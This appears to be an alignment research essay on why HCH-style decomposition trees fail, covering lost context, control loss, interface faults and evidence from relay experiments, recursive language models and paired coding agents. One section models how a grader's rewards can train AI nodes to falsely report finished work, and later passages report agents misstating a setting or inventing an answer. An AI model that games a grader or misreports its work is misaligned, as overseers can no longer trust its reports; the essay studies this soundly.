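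Bad habits are a more ordinary danger than rebellion by the nodes. According to Wentworth, people tend by reflex to leave out evidence against their own answers, avoid tests that might refute them, and blame other people's work when something fails. People can have these habits without a career to protect, and if Hugh has them, so does every node. The answers that persuade parent nodes to pass them up the tree may then be the ones that leave out their own weak points.

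The version of HCH affects how much harm this does. In weak HCH, a child can leave out a doubt but can't argue with a critic. In strong HCH, a parent can reply with an objection, which clears up misunderstandings but also gives the child a chance to defend his answer. The parent can partly guard against this by asking a fresh copy to find the mistake in the answer, without telling him that another copy of Hugh wrote it. The fresh copy has no answer of his own to defend and may take pride in finding a fault.

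We can't assume even this much about a trained tree. Shah pictures its nodes as AI systems that are simply trying to do the task, without a person's other wants. He acknowledges that this leaves open how to get such a system, which he considers the hard part. Training may teach a model to produce whatever earns a reward. If convincing a parent that the work is finished earns the reward, the model can be in the same position as the inspector with the thousand welds.

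Suppose that a grader pays a model R for work that it accepts as finished, takes away P if it catches a false claim, and pays h for an honest report of failure. If the grader catches a share d of the false claims, a model that hasn't finished earns on average

(1 − d)R − dP

by saying that it has. If R is 1, d is 0.6 and there is no penalty, this comes to 0.4. A grader who pays 0.2 for honest reports is then training the model to overstate its work, even though it catches most of the false claims. With a penalty of 1 the false claim earns −0.2 on average, and honesty pays better. But the grader has to detect false claims in the first place, and people want decomposition trees for questions whose answers are hard to check.

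False reports of success do more damage in a tree than the failures they conceal. Suppose each child finishes its task 80 percent of the time and falsely claims success half the time when it fails. Then 90 percent of children report success, and one in nine of those reports is false. If a parent receives ten reports of success, the chance that all ten are true is only 31 percent, assuming that failures are independent. If the children were honest, about two in ten would report failure, and the parent could send those questions out again.

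Garicano and Rayo write that when output is hard to measure, economists generally recommend rewarding people less for results and more for how they do the work. In a trained tree, the equivalent is to give a model feedback on its reasoning and not on whether it claims success. One commenter suggested that requiring transparent reasoning for this purpose could hamper a tree as outside rules hamper real bureaucracies. Shah was unsure whether the requirement would do harm. He mostly disagreed that the feedback would be as bad as such rules, because the outsiders who impose them give little thought to their effects, and he expects developers to give a lot of thought to the feedback they give a model.

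## Lost context: what a worker needs to know and is not told

A child can be honest, careful and open about its evidence and still leave out a fact its parent needs. This happens when neither knows that the fact matters, and shared values don't prevent it.

### From an intention to a short answer

Suppose the governors of a school want a new heating system that will have the children warm at nine in the morning. They ask an HCH tree for the cheapest way to heat the school over the next twenty years. They don't mention that the building is unheated all weekend, because they have known it for so long that it doesn't occur to them. The omission wouldn't matter much if the tree recommended a large gas boiler, which can warm a cold building quickly, but it would matter a lot if the tree recommended a small heat pump. To know which facts to include, the governors would have to know which systems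 the tree will consider.

Wentworth sees this as a basic difficulty for HCH. He says that once someone has put a problem into English, the words are already a stand-in for what the person wants. He adds that in software development, a boss can explain the whole problem in reasonable detail, without splitting it, and the staff may still solve the wrong one.

Hugh then splits the question. He asks one child how much heat a 1930s school of 3,000 square metres uses in a year. He doesn't say that he is choosing between heating systems, because the child can work out an annual figure without knowing that.

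The child goes through the year month by month and answers "about 300,000 kilowatt-hours". It also finds that the building needs 250 kilowatts on the coldest mornings, but leaves this out because the question was about the year. Hugh divides 300,000 by 2,000 hours of heating, gets 150 kilowatts, and asks another child what a heat pump of that size costs. The tree's final recommendation is well supported, but the system it recommends can't heat the school in January.

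Each sender left something out because its importance depended on a fact that someone else had. The child left out the peak because it didn't know that anyone would size a heat pump from its answer, and Hugh hadn't said what the answer was for because he didn't know that the peak was so far above the average.

In strong HCH the child could ask Hugh what the figure is for. In weak HCH it can only return that question as its answer, and Hugh must then write a better question for a new copy. In ideal HCH, Hugh can repeat this as often as he likes. In a bounded tree, the number of nodes wasted depends on when the child asks. A child that asks before delegating anything wastes one node. A child with three full levels of helpers below it, at ten children per node, may waste 1,111 if it discovers the ambiguity only while combining their answers. Asking back also works only when the child notices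 that something is unclear, and "how much heat in a year?" gives it no reason to think so.

Hugh could instead tell every child to report anything else it found that might matter. This would have saved the school, but it works less well in a deeper tree. Suppose a hundred grandchildren each add five facts. Each of the ten children then receives fifty extra facts, and if each passes on only five, the top node sees 50 out of 500. The children have to choose those facts without knowing what the top node needs, so the original problem recurs one level higher.

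Copies have one advantage over employees, which is that a copy who gets an odd question can ask himself why he would have asked it. A copy of Hugh might well guess that somebody is choosing a heating system. This works best near the top of the tree, because further down, a copy who has to look up how well brick conducts heat could be working on almost anything.

The copies of Hugh also share everything he knew beforehand, whereas in a large software project, few of the programmers may know much about what the program is for. Suppose a hospital orders a program for planning shifts, and only two of its hundred programmers know that nurses need half an hour of overlap to hand over their patients. The other ninety-eight won't allow for the overlap, and won't ask about it, because they don't know there is anything to ask. If Hugh has worked as a nurse, every copy knows about handovers. But when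 a node discovers something during the work, only that node knows it.

### Control loss from level to level

The standard model of how such losses build up comes from the economist Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). In it, *a* is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If *a* is the same at every level, the fraction that survives *d* levels is *a*ᵈ.

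| Share kept at each level (a) | After 2 levels | After 5 levels | After 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Part of this loss happens in transmission. Messages change as people pass them on, and a superior who takes on more subordinates without more hours learns less about each. The rest comes from subordinates having their own aims. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote Williamson as saying that control loss exists even when subordinates and superiors have exactly the same aims, and all the more when they don't.

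Only the conflict of aims comes from incentives, so only that part of the loss disappears among copies. We can't estimate the size of that part from the model, because a single number covers all the causes of loss. If half of a 10 percent loss at each level came from self-interest, removing it would raise *a* to 0.95, and 77 percent of the original intention would survive five levels instead of 59 percent. The tree would still lose nearly a quarter of what Hugh wanted.

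Williamson relied for evidence about transmission on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people redrew an owl, each working from the previous drawing, and the result was recognisably a cat. Bartlett found that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. Participants often believed they had passed on everything important and had at most left out inessential details. They had little reason to think otherwise, since they couldn't compare their version with the original.

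These experiments overstate the danger for a tree, because a tree works with text. A parent can paste the governors' question word for word into every subquestion, and each child can do the same for its own children. Nodes will still misread the question sometimes, but they will all be working from the original wording instead of a repeatedly retold version.

The economists Marris and Mueller objected to the model, arguing that effective monitoring could keep errors from building up, so that an organisation could grow without limit and stay efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, partly because monitoring cannot make a copy more faithful than its original. They are right about a chain in which each person hears only from the one before, but a node that has the original question can notice when its own task no longer fits that question. If nodes catch and repair half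 the mismatches at each level, an *a* of 0.9 becomes 0.95.

Passing the question down adds little reading. If every message on the way to a node is a hundred words long, a node five levels down has about 500 extra words to read, which takes two or three minutes out of fifteen. Both weak and strong HCH permit this, and the extra reading usually fits within a bounded tree's limits. Passing the question down can't supply what the governors never wrote down, but the child working out the school's heat would at least have seen that someone was comparing heating systems.

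Collman would go further, and suggested that the top node in ideal HCH needn't split the question at first. It could forward the question unaltered to all of his competing teams of copies, with pointers back to the parent's material at every step, though a bounded tree wouldn't have the resources for this.

Williamson's explanation of why firms don't grow forever doesn't carry over directly to a tree. If each superior has *s* subordinates, the useful output of the lowest level is proportional to (as)ᵈ. With ten subordinates each, an *a* of 0.9 and five levels, 100,000 workers do as much useful work as 59,049 perfectly informed ones. Another level would multiply useful output by nine but the wage bill by ten, so at some point growth stops being profitable. A tree has no wage bill, so if its output could simply be added up, like bricks, control loss would never be a reason to stop adding levels.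 But a tree has to produce one answer, and if two-fifths of the parts answer the wrong question, the other three-fifths may be worthless.

van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also added time to the model. In their simulation a boss asks a completely honest worker for information, gives orders based on what she learns, and then asks again. Each message gets slightly garbled, and a boss with poor information also asks for the wrong things. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, control suddenly collapsed and never recovered. They conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable.

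The simulation gives little support to such a general claim. In an earlier version, where the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the requests, control varied but did not collapse. It collapsed only in a later version, where poor requests distorted the answers more than proportionally. A node in HCH also lasts far fewer than a hundred rounds. Still, the mechanism can operate on a small scale within one node. Once Hugh believed that 150 kilowatts was enough, he next asked about the price of the wrong heat pump, and a correct answer could only take him further from the right system.

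### Ought's relay experiment

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment Ought ran between September and November 2018, based on an idea from Buck Shlegeris. People solved programming problems in relay. The first player saw only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A new player, who had seen none of this work, then took over both for the next ten minutes, and so on. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles that checks answers automatically. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

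A total of 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

Solving only four of the 40 problems makes the method look worse than it was. Forty-eight hours averages 72 minutes per problem, and 15 of the problems had at most five players, and so at most 50 minutes. A single programmer would have failed to finish some of these in the same time. One problem counted as unsolved even though the players' answer was off by only 0.00000001. Goldhaber and Evans say that relay with inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than working alone, but note that they didn't rigorously compare the two.

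The longest chain is more troubling. Forty-one players had nearly seven hours between them for a problem about numbers whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made substantial progress, but one wrong line of code survived until the last player. The program kept track of digits with a row of true-or-false values, and this line set the value for a number's first digit to "false". A player could see the mistake only by understanding how the rest of the program used that value, and ten minutes wasn't enough for that.

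The relay's lost context differs from the school's. The relay players had the original problem, all the notes and all the code, but not enough time to take it all in. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases needing the whole ten minutes to read the problem and what others had tried. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

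The Relay experiment shows that giving everyone all the information is a poor remedy for lost context when time is short. It doesn't show what happens to workers who see only their own subquestion. Ought built Relay to find out what strategies people come up with when the software doesn't impose a tree of questions and answers, and used a separate program, Mosaic, for actual trees. In weak HCH, the parent would have to write the right self-contained task. In the longest chain, that task would have been something like "check that this line treats the first digit correctly", which a parent could write only after almost finding the bug.

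Before anyone played, Shah predicted that the relay would struggle with a harder problem, the one Shlegeris had used to introduce the idea, which asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to give exactly five cubes. Shlegeris thought he could probably solve it in five hours. Shah expected the relay to take more than fifty times as long, which would mean over 250 hours of work and 1,500 players, and his intuition was that they would never finish. He acknowledged that he wasn't properly imagining the clever strategies players might develop. He was more hopeful about 45-minute problems, though he suspected that the fifth player might ignore the notes and solve the problem alone.

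The relay used shorter problems than the one with the cubes, so it didn't test the figure of fifty. Shah was right about the general difficulty, and his reason applies to HCH. He thought it would be hard to explain things even between two copies of himself if only one knew the answer, and much harder between different people. Copies would therefore do better than the relay players, but they would still have difficulty.

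Shah later said that he would have been significantly more optimistic if players had had 30 minutes each, even on relatively harder problems, though he couldn't find an earlier statement of his to that effect. Simple arithmetic supports him, because if a player needs eight minutes to get oriented, a 10-minute turn leaves two minutes for work and a 30-minute turn leaves 22, so tripling the turn gives eleven times as much working time.

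A tree with limited total time may do better with fewer nodes that each get more time. If it has 2,500 hours in total and every node needs ten minutes to get oriented, having fewer nodes leaves more of those hours for the work itself.

| Time per node | Number of nodes | Working time per node | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10,000 | 5 minutes | 833 hours |
| 30 minutes | 5,000 | 20 minutes | 1,667 hours |
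| 1 hour | 2,500 | 50 minutes | 2,083 hours |
| 5 hours | 500 | 290 minutes | 2,417 hours |

The table leaves out that deeper understanding also improves the work. Another participant in the debate about HCH had worked in many design teams of about ten people, who had to explain things to each other constantly until their knowledge overlapped heavily. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, which only someone who knew about both could have seen. He was sure that a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, would have failed.

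Ideal HCH doesn't require short working times, since Hugh can take as long as he likes. One reason to keep them short, as a commenter on the relay experiment explained, is that amplification and distillation start from a model trained to imitate a person, and it is much easier to collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes than of what they do in ten years. The designers of a trained tree therefore have to weigh how much context each node can absorb against how many examples they can collect.

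### Language models that call themselves

AI systems that work through long texts face the same problem, because a language model can read only a limited amount at once. In recursive summarisation, a model summarises each part of a text, then summarises the summaries, and so on. Wu, Christiano and others applied this to whole books in 2021. When a model summarises the third chapter of a detective novel, it doesn't have the twentieth, where the gardener's left-handedness turns out to matter. If it leaves that detail out, no later summary can restore it.

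Many current systems similarly use compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary when the model's context window fills up. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) object in *Recursive Language Models* that compaction assumes the system can safely forget some early details. Their alternative relies mainly on a pointer and is one of the closest things to a bounded tree that anyone has run.

In a recursive language model, the software stores the long text as a variable in a programming environment and at first gives the top model only its length and opening. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send pieces to other copies, each with a question. The software stores their answers in new variables and shows the top model only what its code prints, cut off if it is too long. The top model can therefore go back to any sentence of the original at any time, but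 a child gets only the piece and the question its parent sent, so it can't look up what the parent left out. This puts the system somewhere between weak and strong HCH. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a stricter version, nearer to weak HCH, in which each running copy sees only its own local text and returns only its answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested two models, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, at maximum depths from 0 to 3. At depth 0 the model has the stored text but no helpers. At depth 1 it can call helpers, and at depths 2 and 3 helpers can call helpers of their own. The scores below are percentages, and the costs are in dollars per question, averaged over the four tasks.

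| Task | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | | | | | |
| Questions about a large codebase | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| Finding an answer in 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| Labelling and counting every line (OOLONG) | 44 | 36 | 56 | 57 | 58 |
| Comparing all pairs of entries | 0.1 | 44 | 58 | 66 | 76 |
| Average cost | – | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
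| **Qwen3-Coder** | | | | | |
| Questions about a large codebase | 20 | 66 | 56 | 54 | 44 |
| Finding an answer in 1,000 documents | 0 | 46 | 45 | 68 | 69 |
| Labelling and counting every line (OOLONG) | 36 | 44 | 48 | 26 | 32 |
| Comparing all pairs of entries | 0.1 | 17 | 23 | 19 | 21 |
| Average cost | – | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Most of the improvement in the first two tasks came from the pointer. GPT-5 alone couldn't read a thousand documents, but with the documents in a variable and no helpers it answered 88 percent of the questions correctly. Adding helpers raised that by only three or four points. Compaction scored 71 percent on this task. The comparison is a little unfair because a much smaller model wrote the summaries to save money, but Qwen3-Coder also did worse with compaction (38 percent) than with a pointer. Helpers made more difference when the answer depended on nearly every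 line of the text.

These results are encouraging for trees because GPT-5's scores mostly rose with depth, whereas they should fall if a fixed share of the context disappeared at every level. Cost did not clearly rise either, although GPT-5's helpers were copies of a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. But depth here is only an upper limit, so a model allowed three levels may use one. Some of the differences are also too small to mean much, because OOLONG has only 50 questions and the task with pairs has 20.

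More importantly, these tasks hardly test the losses in the school example. Each task has a complete question and a text that contains everything relevant. Nobody has an unstated purpose, and the parent usually knows exactly what it needs from each piece. The results show that models can divide a long text, which is easier than dividing an open-ended problem.

As depth increased from 1 to 3, Qwen3-Coder became more expensive and its average score fell slightly, from 43 to 41 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to its programming mistakes, which cause failures at every level where a copy writes code. These mistakes reflect a lack of skill rather than missing context. Without a warning in its instructions, the model also used thousands of helpers for basic tasks.

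One of its failures does come close to lost context, and it shows that a pointer to information helps only if the node follows it. In the task with pairs, Qwen3-Coder used helpers to label all the entries, wrote a program to list the matching pairs, and stored the finished list in a variable. It then checked the list, did not accept it, and redid the work five times. When the software finally required an answer, Qwen3-Coder made up a wrong one instead of returning the list, which was still in the variable.

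The instructions that Zhang and colleagues gave the models also show how easily a parent can drop context. In one worked example, the parent sends each helper a chunk of text together with the original question. In another, it asks the helpers only to summarise their sections, then tries to answer the original question from the summaries. A helper in the second example has to guess what matters, like someone summarising the detective novel, although the parent could include the question by adding a few words.

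In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the experiment with two other models and found that more depth did harm. The simpler task was to find a number hidden in a long, irrelevant text.

| Task and model | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden number, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Hidden number, Kimi K2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0 | 42 | 34 |
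| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 87 | 60 | 55 |

DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find a hidden number when working alone, 89 seconds at depth 1, and 345 seconds at depth 2. Models printed lines of code instead of answers, or kept calling helpers to check what they had already established.

Wang ran each condition once with 20 questions, so the fall from 85 to 70 percent amounts to three questions. DeepSeek's zero on OOLONG is misleading too. According to Wang's notes, the model had found the answers but wrapped them in long explanations that the scoring didn't accept, so its rise to 42 percent isn't evidence that helpers made it better at reasoning. Kimi's results are more informative. It could already handle these texts by itself, and its score fell 27 points when the work was split. A tree improves on a single worker only if it gains more from splitting the work than it loses in passing messages,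 and it may never do so if the worker could have read everything alone.

At depth 2, DeepSeek was asked to find the "special magic numbers" hidden in a text. It instead returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are unusually stable. Wang thinks the deeper recursion made the model lose track of the text. A child that received the question without the text would give this answer, but Wang doesn't print the messages between the copies, which could confirm that this happened. The question itself may also have been faulty, since it asked for the magic numbers "for unknown", which looks like a blank the software failed to fill in.

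In theory, keeping a tree shallow to avoid these problems would also limit what it can compute. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) compares what idealised models can compute when each copy has limited space. If the depth has a fixed limit, recursion is no more powerful than methods such as summarisation, where a single worker keeps condensing its own notes. Complexity theorists have proved that HCH-like systems can be much more powerful, but only if the depth grows with the problem. These theorems, too, assume perfect workers, but they place the large theoretical gains in deep trees, where control loss would be worst.

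Extra context can help a lot when it comes from someone who already understands the problem. Zhang and colleagues also tested long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another. A newer model, GPT-5.2, solved 39 percent of them alone, 51 percent as a recursive model, and 66 percent when its instructions also included hints about how to split such problems. In mathematics it scored 26 percent alone, only 6 percent as a recursive model, and 32 percent with the hints. In HCH nobody outside the tree writes such hints, so Hugh has to work out for himself how to split a new problem.

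## Interfaces that nobody foresaw and faults that appear on assembly

Hugh has to split a question before anyone has worked on it, when he knows least about how its parts depend on one another. If he overlooks a dependency, each child can do its part correctly and even test it, and the fault appears only when Hugh puts the parts together. The tree that split divisibility by 60 into divisibility by 6 and by 10 failed this way, because 6 and 10 share a factor of 2.

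An interface is whatever two separately made parts must agree on to work together. Suppose a town asks an HCH tree to plan a Sunday with a running race in the morning and a street market in the afternoon. Hugh asks one child to plan the race and another to plan the market. Their plans can clash in three ways.

- Hugh specifies the interface wrongly. He tells both children that the runners will be off the High Street by noon, but the slowest runners need until one.
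- A child misreads a correct specification. Hugh asks for the north side of the square to stay free for the finish line. He means the northern half, and the child keeps only the northern pavement free.
- Nobody knows that the interface exists. The race plan sends spectators' cars to the only large field near the centre, and the market plan parks the stallholders' vans there. Hugh told neither child about the field because he hadn't thought about parking.

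A second copy who checks the timetable might catch the wrong hour, and a child who restates the instruction in its own words would probably reveal the misreading. Neither check would find the clash over the field, because nobody wrote an instruction about the field.

### How many faults lie at interfaces

Software engineers have counted interface faults for decades. Perry and Evangelist's *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults* and earlier work on the same large system attributed 68 percent of its faults to interfaces. Basili and Perricone put the share at 39 percent in a 1984 study of a different system, according to IfSQ's *39% of errors caused by interfacing*. The gap between the two figures doesn't mean much, because what counts as an interface fault is partly a matter of definition.

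Robyn Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, studied 387 errors that testers found in the software of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Most of the errors that could have endangered a spacecraft arose because programmers had misunderstood how their software had to work with the rest of the spacecraft, or because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed. The second group includes both wrong specifications and needs that nobody had foreseen, a distinction that matters a lot for HCH. It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022) reports that Nakajo's 1991 study of four products also found misunderstood interfaces behind two of the major error patterns.

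Counts like Lutz's probably make interface faults look more common than they are, because her errors came from integration and system testing. By then programmers have usually removed many of the faults inside single parts. For example, if a system starts with 80 internal faults and 20 interface faults, and programmers remove 75 of the internal ones by testing each part alone, interface faults rise from a fifth of the total to four-fifths. A single programmer who writes both halves of a program can also get the interface between them wrong, so these studies don't isolate the harm done by dividing the work.

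Still, interface faults can occur even when everyone wants the right thing. Copies of Hugh share a vocabulary, so they would misread one another less often than programmers misread hardware engineers, but a shared vocabulary doesn't prevent faults caused by a dependency Hugh doesn't know about.

### Coordination neglect

People also seem to look for dependencies less than they should. In *Coordination Neglect* (2000), Chip Heath and Nancy Staudenmayer argue that organisations coordinate badly partly because of how individuals think about organising. People concentrate on dividing a task and give too little thought to putting it back together. They try to perfect single components when the result depends on how several work together. When they do communicate, they explain too little because they find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know.

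Elizabeth Newton's 1990 experiment shows how large that last error can be. Participants tapped the rhythms of well-known songs on a table and predicted that listeners would recognise about half of them. The listeners recognised 3 out of 120.

A habit of thought can operate within one person, so copies of Hugh would inherit his, and every parent in the tree would apply it when splitting its own question. It wouldn't help much that the recipient of a subquestion is also a copy, because he would share the parent's background knowledge but not what the parent had in mind when writing the subquestion.

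Heath and Staudenmayer don't estimate how many projects fail because of this habit. A tree could partly correct it if the protocol required each parent to write down, before sending out any subquestion, how it will combine the answers and what might make two of them clash. If Hugh had written down why 6 and 10 should be enough for 60, he might well have noticed the shared factor. With the race and the market, he would at least have spent a few minutes looking for things both plans might use, though he might not have thought of parking.

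### Siblings who cannot talk

Colleagues in an office often discover a dependency by accident. For example, the person planning the race mentions the field over lunch, and the person planning the market says the vans are going there.

Marcelo Cataldo and James Herbsleb have measured how well developers' communication fits the dependencies in their work. Let A be a table with a row for each developer and a column for each file, with a 1 wherever the developer works on the file. Let D be a table showing which files depend on each other. The product

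A × D × Aᵀ

then shows which pairs of developers need to coordinate, because one works on something that depends on the other's work. The fit is the share of those pairs who are actually in contact. If 40 pairs need to coordinate and 30 do, it is 0.75.

In a 2006 study with Patrick Wagstrom and Kathleen Carley, they found that developers completed changes to a large system significantly faster when the fit was better. Speed doesn't matter in ideal HCH, so their later *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (2013) is more relevant. It found that gaps between needed and actual coordination were also associated with more software failures in two large projects. These are correlations, and well-run teams may both talk more and write better code. The method also depends on hindsight, because the 2006 study inferred which files depended on each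 other from records of which ones developers had changed together. A manager couldn't have gotten the full list from the initial plan.

In weak HCH, siblings never communicate directly, so everything has to pass through the parent. This does little harm when the parent knows about a dependency, since it can settle the matter in the wording of its questions. Unknown dependencies become a bigger problem, because only the parent could discover them, and it sees only two short answers, such as "a ten-kilometre route with 14 marshals", which doesn't mention a field.

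Hugh can ask for the full plans and give each pair to a fresh copy to check whether they clash. Ten children make 45 pairs, which is manageable. But if each child has ten children of its own, the hundred grandchildren make 4,950 pairs, 4,500 of them across different branches. Only the top node is above both members of such a pair, and it normally sees neither answer. A sensible split puts dependent tasks in the same branch, so most real dependencies should be among the other 450 pairs, but Hugh can do this only for dependencies he knows about. Three plans can also clash even when any two of them would fit together, for example if each needs half of the field, and a hundred plans make 161,700 groups of three.

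Ideal HCH has enough copies to make all these comparisons, but each child must pass up its full plan and somebody must think to ask for the comparisons. A bounded tree usually has too few copies. In strong HCH, nodes could mark the land they use on a shared map, and the second one to claim the field would see the conflict at once. But somebody still has to decide what the map should record, and a map that records only land won't show a conflict if both events also rely on the town's only first-aid team.

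### The wiring of the A380

A well-known case of parts that didn't fit is the wiring of the Airbus A380, a passenger jet. Factories in Germany, France, Britain and Spain built sections of the aircraft, which Airbus joined in Toulouse. Each aircraft needed about 530 kilometres of wiring. Workers in Hamburg installed bundles of wire in their fuselage sections, but when mechanics in Toulouse tried to connect them, some were too short. Deliveries fell about two years behind schedule. In October 2006 EADS, the parent company of Airbus, estimated that the delays would reduce its profits by 4.8 billion euros by 2010.

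Designers in Germany and Spain were still using version 4 of the design program CATIA, while those in France and Britain had moved to version 5. Information could go missing when engineers transferred a design between versions. The wiring was especially vulnerable because Airbus had replaced some copper with aluminium to save weight, and aluminium wire needed its own rules about how sharply it could bend, which didn't transfer easily. A wrong bend changes the length a wire needs.

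Airbus emphasised a different cause, saying that it had introduced the three-dimensional digital model for the wiring too late and that staff were still learning to use it. Airlines also wanted many different cabins, so designers were still changing the wiring while factories were installing it.

According to press accounts, the sites were still using different versions so late in the project because rivalry between them had kept them from settling on one set of tools. Airbus had begun as a consortium of national companies and became a single company only in 2001, and EADS had a French and a German chief executive. The press also reported that managers in Hamburg had been slow to admit how bad things were. It is hard to say how much of the two-year delay was due to rivalry, since the companies and managers involved all had reasons to blame someone else.

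Identical copies of Hugh would have avoided the rivalry and very probably the two versions of CATIA, since Hugh would have learned one program before he was copied. No copy would have had a national site to protect or a reason to hide bad news, and those motives may account for most of the damage. Engineers can repair a mismatch between two programs fairly cheaply if they hear about it early, but the A380's became expensive because it lasted until assembly.

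But wires run through every section of an aircraft, so any division into sections cuts across the wiring. A changed galley in one section alters the length of wires in the next. Copies designing the sections in parallel would have the same difficulty, and could even create their own version of the software problem. One branch might measure a bundle along its centre and another along its outer edge. Both methods are sensible, and in weak HCH neither branch would know that the other had chosen differently.

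The A380 is weaker evidence about unknown interfaces than it first seems, because engineers knew where the sections met and that the sites used different versions of the design software. They seem to have underestimated how much the difference would matter, and more communication among people with the same interests might well have corrected that.

### Are good interfaces scarce?

Wentworth thinks this kind of trouble is normal because good interfaces are scarce. In his essay *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, an interface is whatever translates between two structures that don't match. One of his examples is a fridge owned by the design writer Don Norman. It had separate controls labelled "freezer" and "refrigerator", but only one thermostat and one cooling unit. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so each control changed both temperatures.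 If Hugh followed the labels and assigned one child to each compartment, each child would keep undoing the other's work.

The essay's evidence is mostly economic. People pay tax accountants, lawyers and programmers a great deal to translate what they want into a complicated system's terms. Honest people within a single company also fail at this. Wentworth once overheard a designer ask an engineer to put something at the top of a web page without moving anything else. They argued for about half an hour, even though both knew they were misunderstanding each other. The designer's tools built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's from the top down, so the same request meant different things to them.

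This is the argument behind Wentworth's doubts about splitting new problems in HCH. He adds that anyone who could split them reliably would make a lot of money. He accepts that some splits work well, such as production lines and markets in interchangeable goods, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But HCH needs a good split for nearly every subproblem, and he thinks a single subproblem that nobody can split may ruin the whole answer. If a question involves a hundred subproblems and Hugh has a 98 percent chance of splitting each one well, he will split all of them well only about 13 percent of the time.

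The high fees are only moderately good evidence. Lawyers are expensive partly because their training takes years, and ideal HCH can give a copy years to train if Hugh wants it to. The difficulty of finding new ways to split a task is a stronger argument, but human managers rarely get to try fifty of them, and defenders of HCH have three replies that rely on plentiful labour.

A parent can split the question again after a failed assembly. It learns from the first attempt that both plans need the field, and can write this into the next pair of questions. But it learns this only after all the helpers below have done their work, which uses a large share of a bounded tree's resources.

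The parent can also try many splits at once. If each has a 5 percent chance of being good and the chances are independent, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of fifty splits is good. However, the chances are unlikely to be fully independent when one person invents all the splits.

The remaining reply is that nodes could share documents. Collman's pointers back to the parent's material would help most with misreadings. A document that all the nodes can write to would sometimes expose an unknown dependency, as the shared map did.

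Whether retrying a failed split helps depends on why it failed. If Hugh fails to split 2 percent of subproblems because of bad luck, a second and third attempt will make failure very rare. But if he could never find a good split for 1 percent of subproblems, more attempts won't help with those, and a question with a hundred subproblems will avoid all of them only 37 percent of the time. No study has measured which case is closer to the truth for the questions people would want to ask HCH.

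Trying again and trying many splits also require the parent to recognise a failed assembly. In software, a failed assembly often crashes the program, but two halves of a policy argument can rest on contradictory assumptions and still read smoothly as one essay.

### Pairs of coding agents

Tests on AI coding agents provide some evidence, because two agents that run the same model are closer to being copies than any two people. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program and saw only its own instructions. The agents worked on separate copies of the code but could message each other at any time. Software then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features, and the pair passed only if all the tests passed.

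The features were small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and programmers had first written a joint solution for each set, so the features could always be combined. But in 77 percent of the tasks, the reference solutions conflicted with each other. For comparison, a single agent also attempted both features. The percentages below come from the published counts of solved tasks.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
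|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Letting agents send messages changed success rates by less than 1.5 percentage points for every model, but it did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same lines in different ways. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for other pairs. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents mostly told each other where they would edit and said much less about what their code would do.

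In one task, two agents each had to add an option to a function that sorts items into groups. The first agent's option would distinguish capital letters from small ones and be off by default. The second agent's option would reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The second agent added both options to avoid a conflict, and reported that the capital-letter option was on by default. The first agent had stated the correct setting, but neither agent checked it or noticed the discrepancy.

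Some merges produced a broken program even though there was no conflict. Two agents working on images agreed that one would correct a picture's rotation before the other cropped it. Both expected their changes to merge without conflict, and they did, but the merged program lacked the rotation step and failed the test for it.

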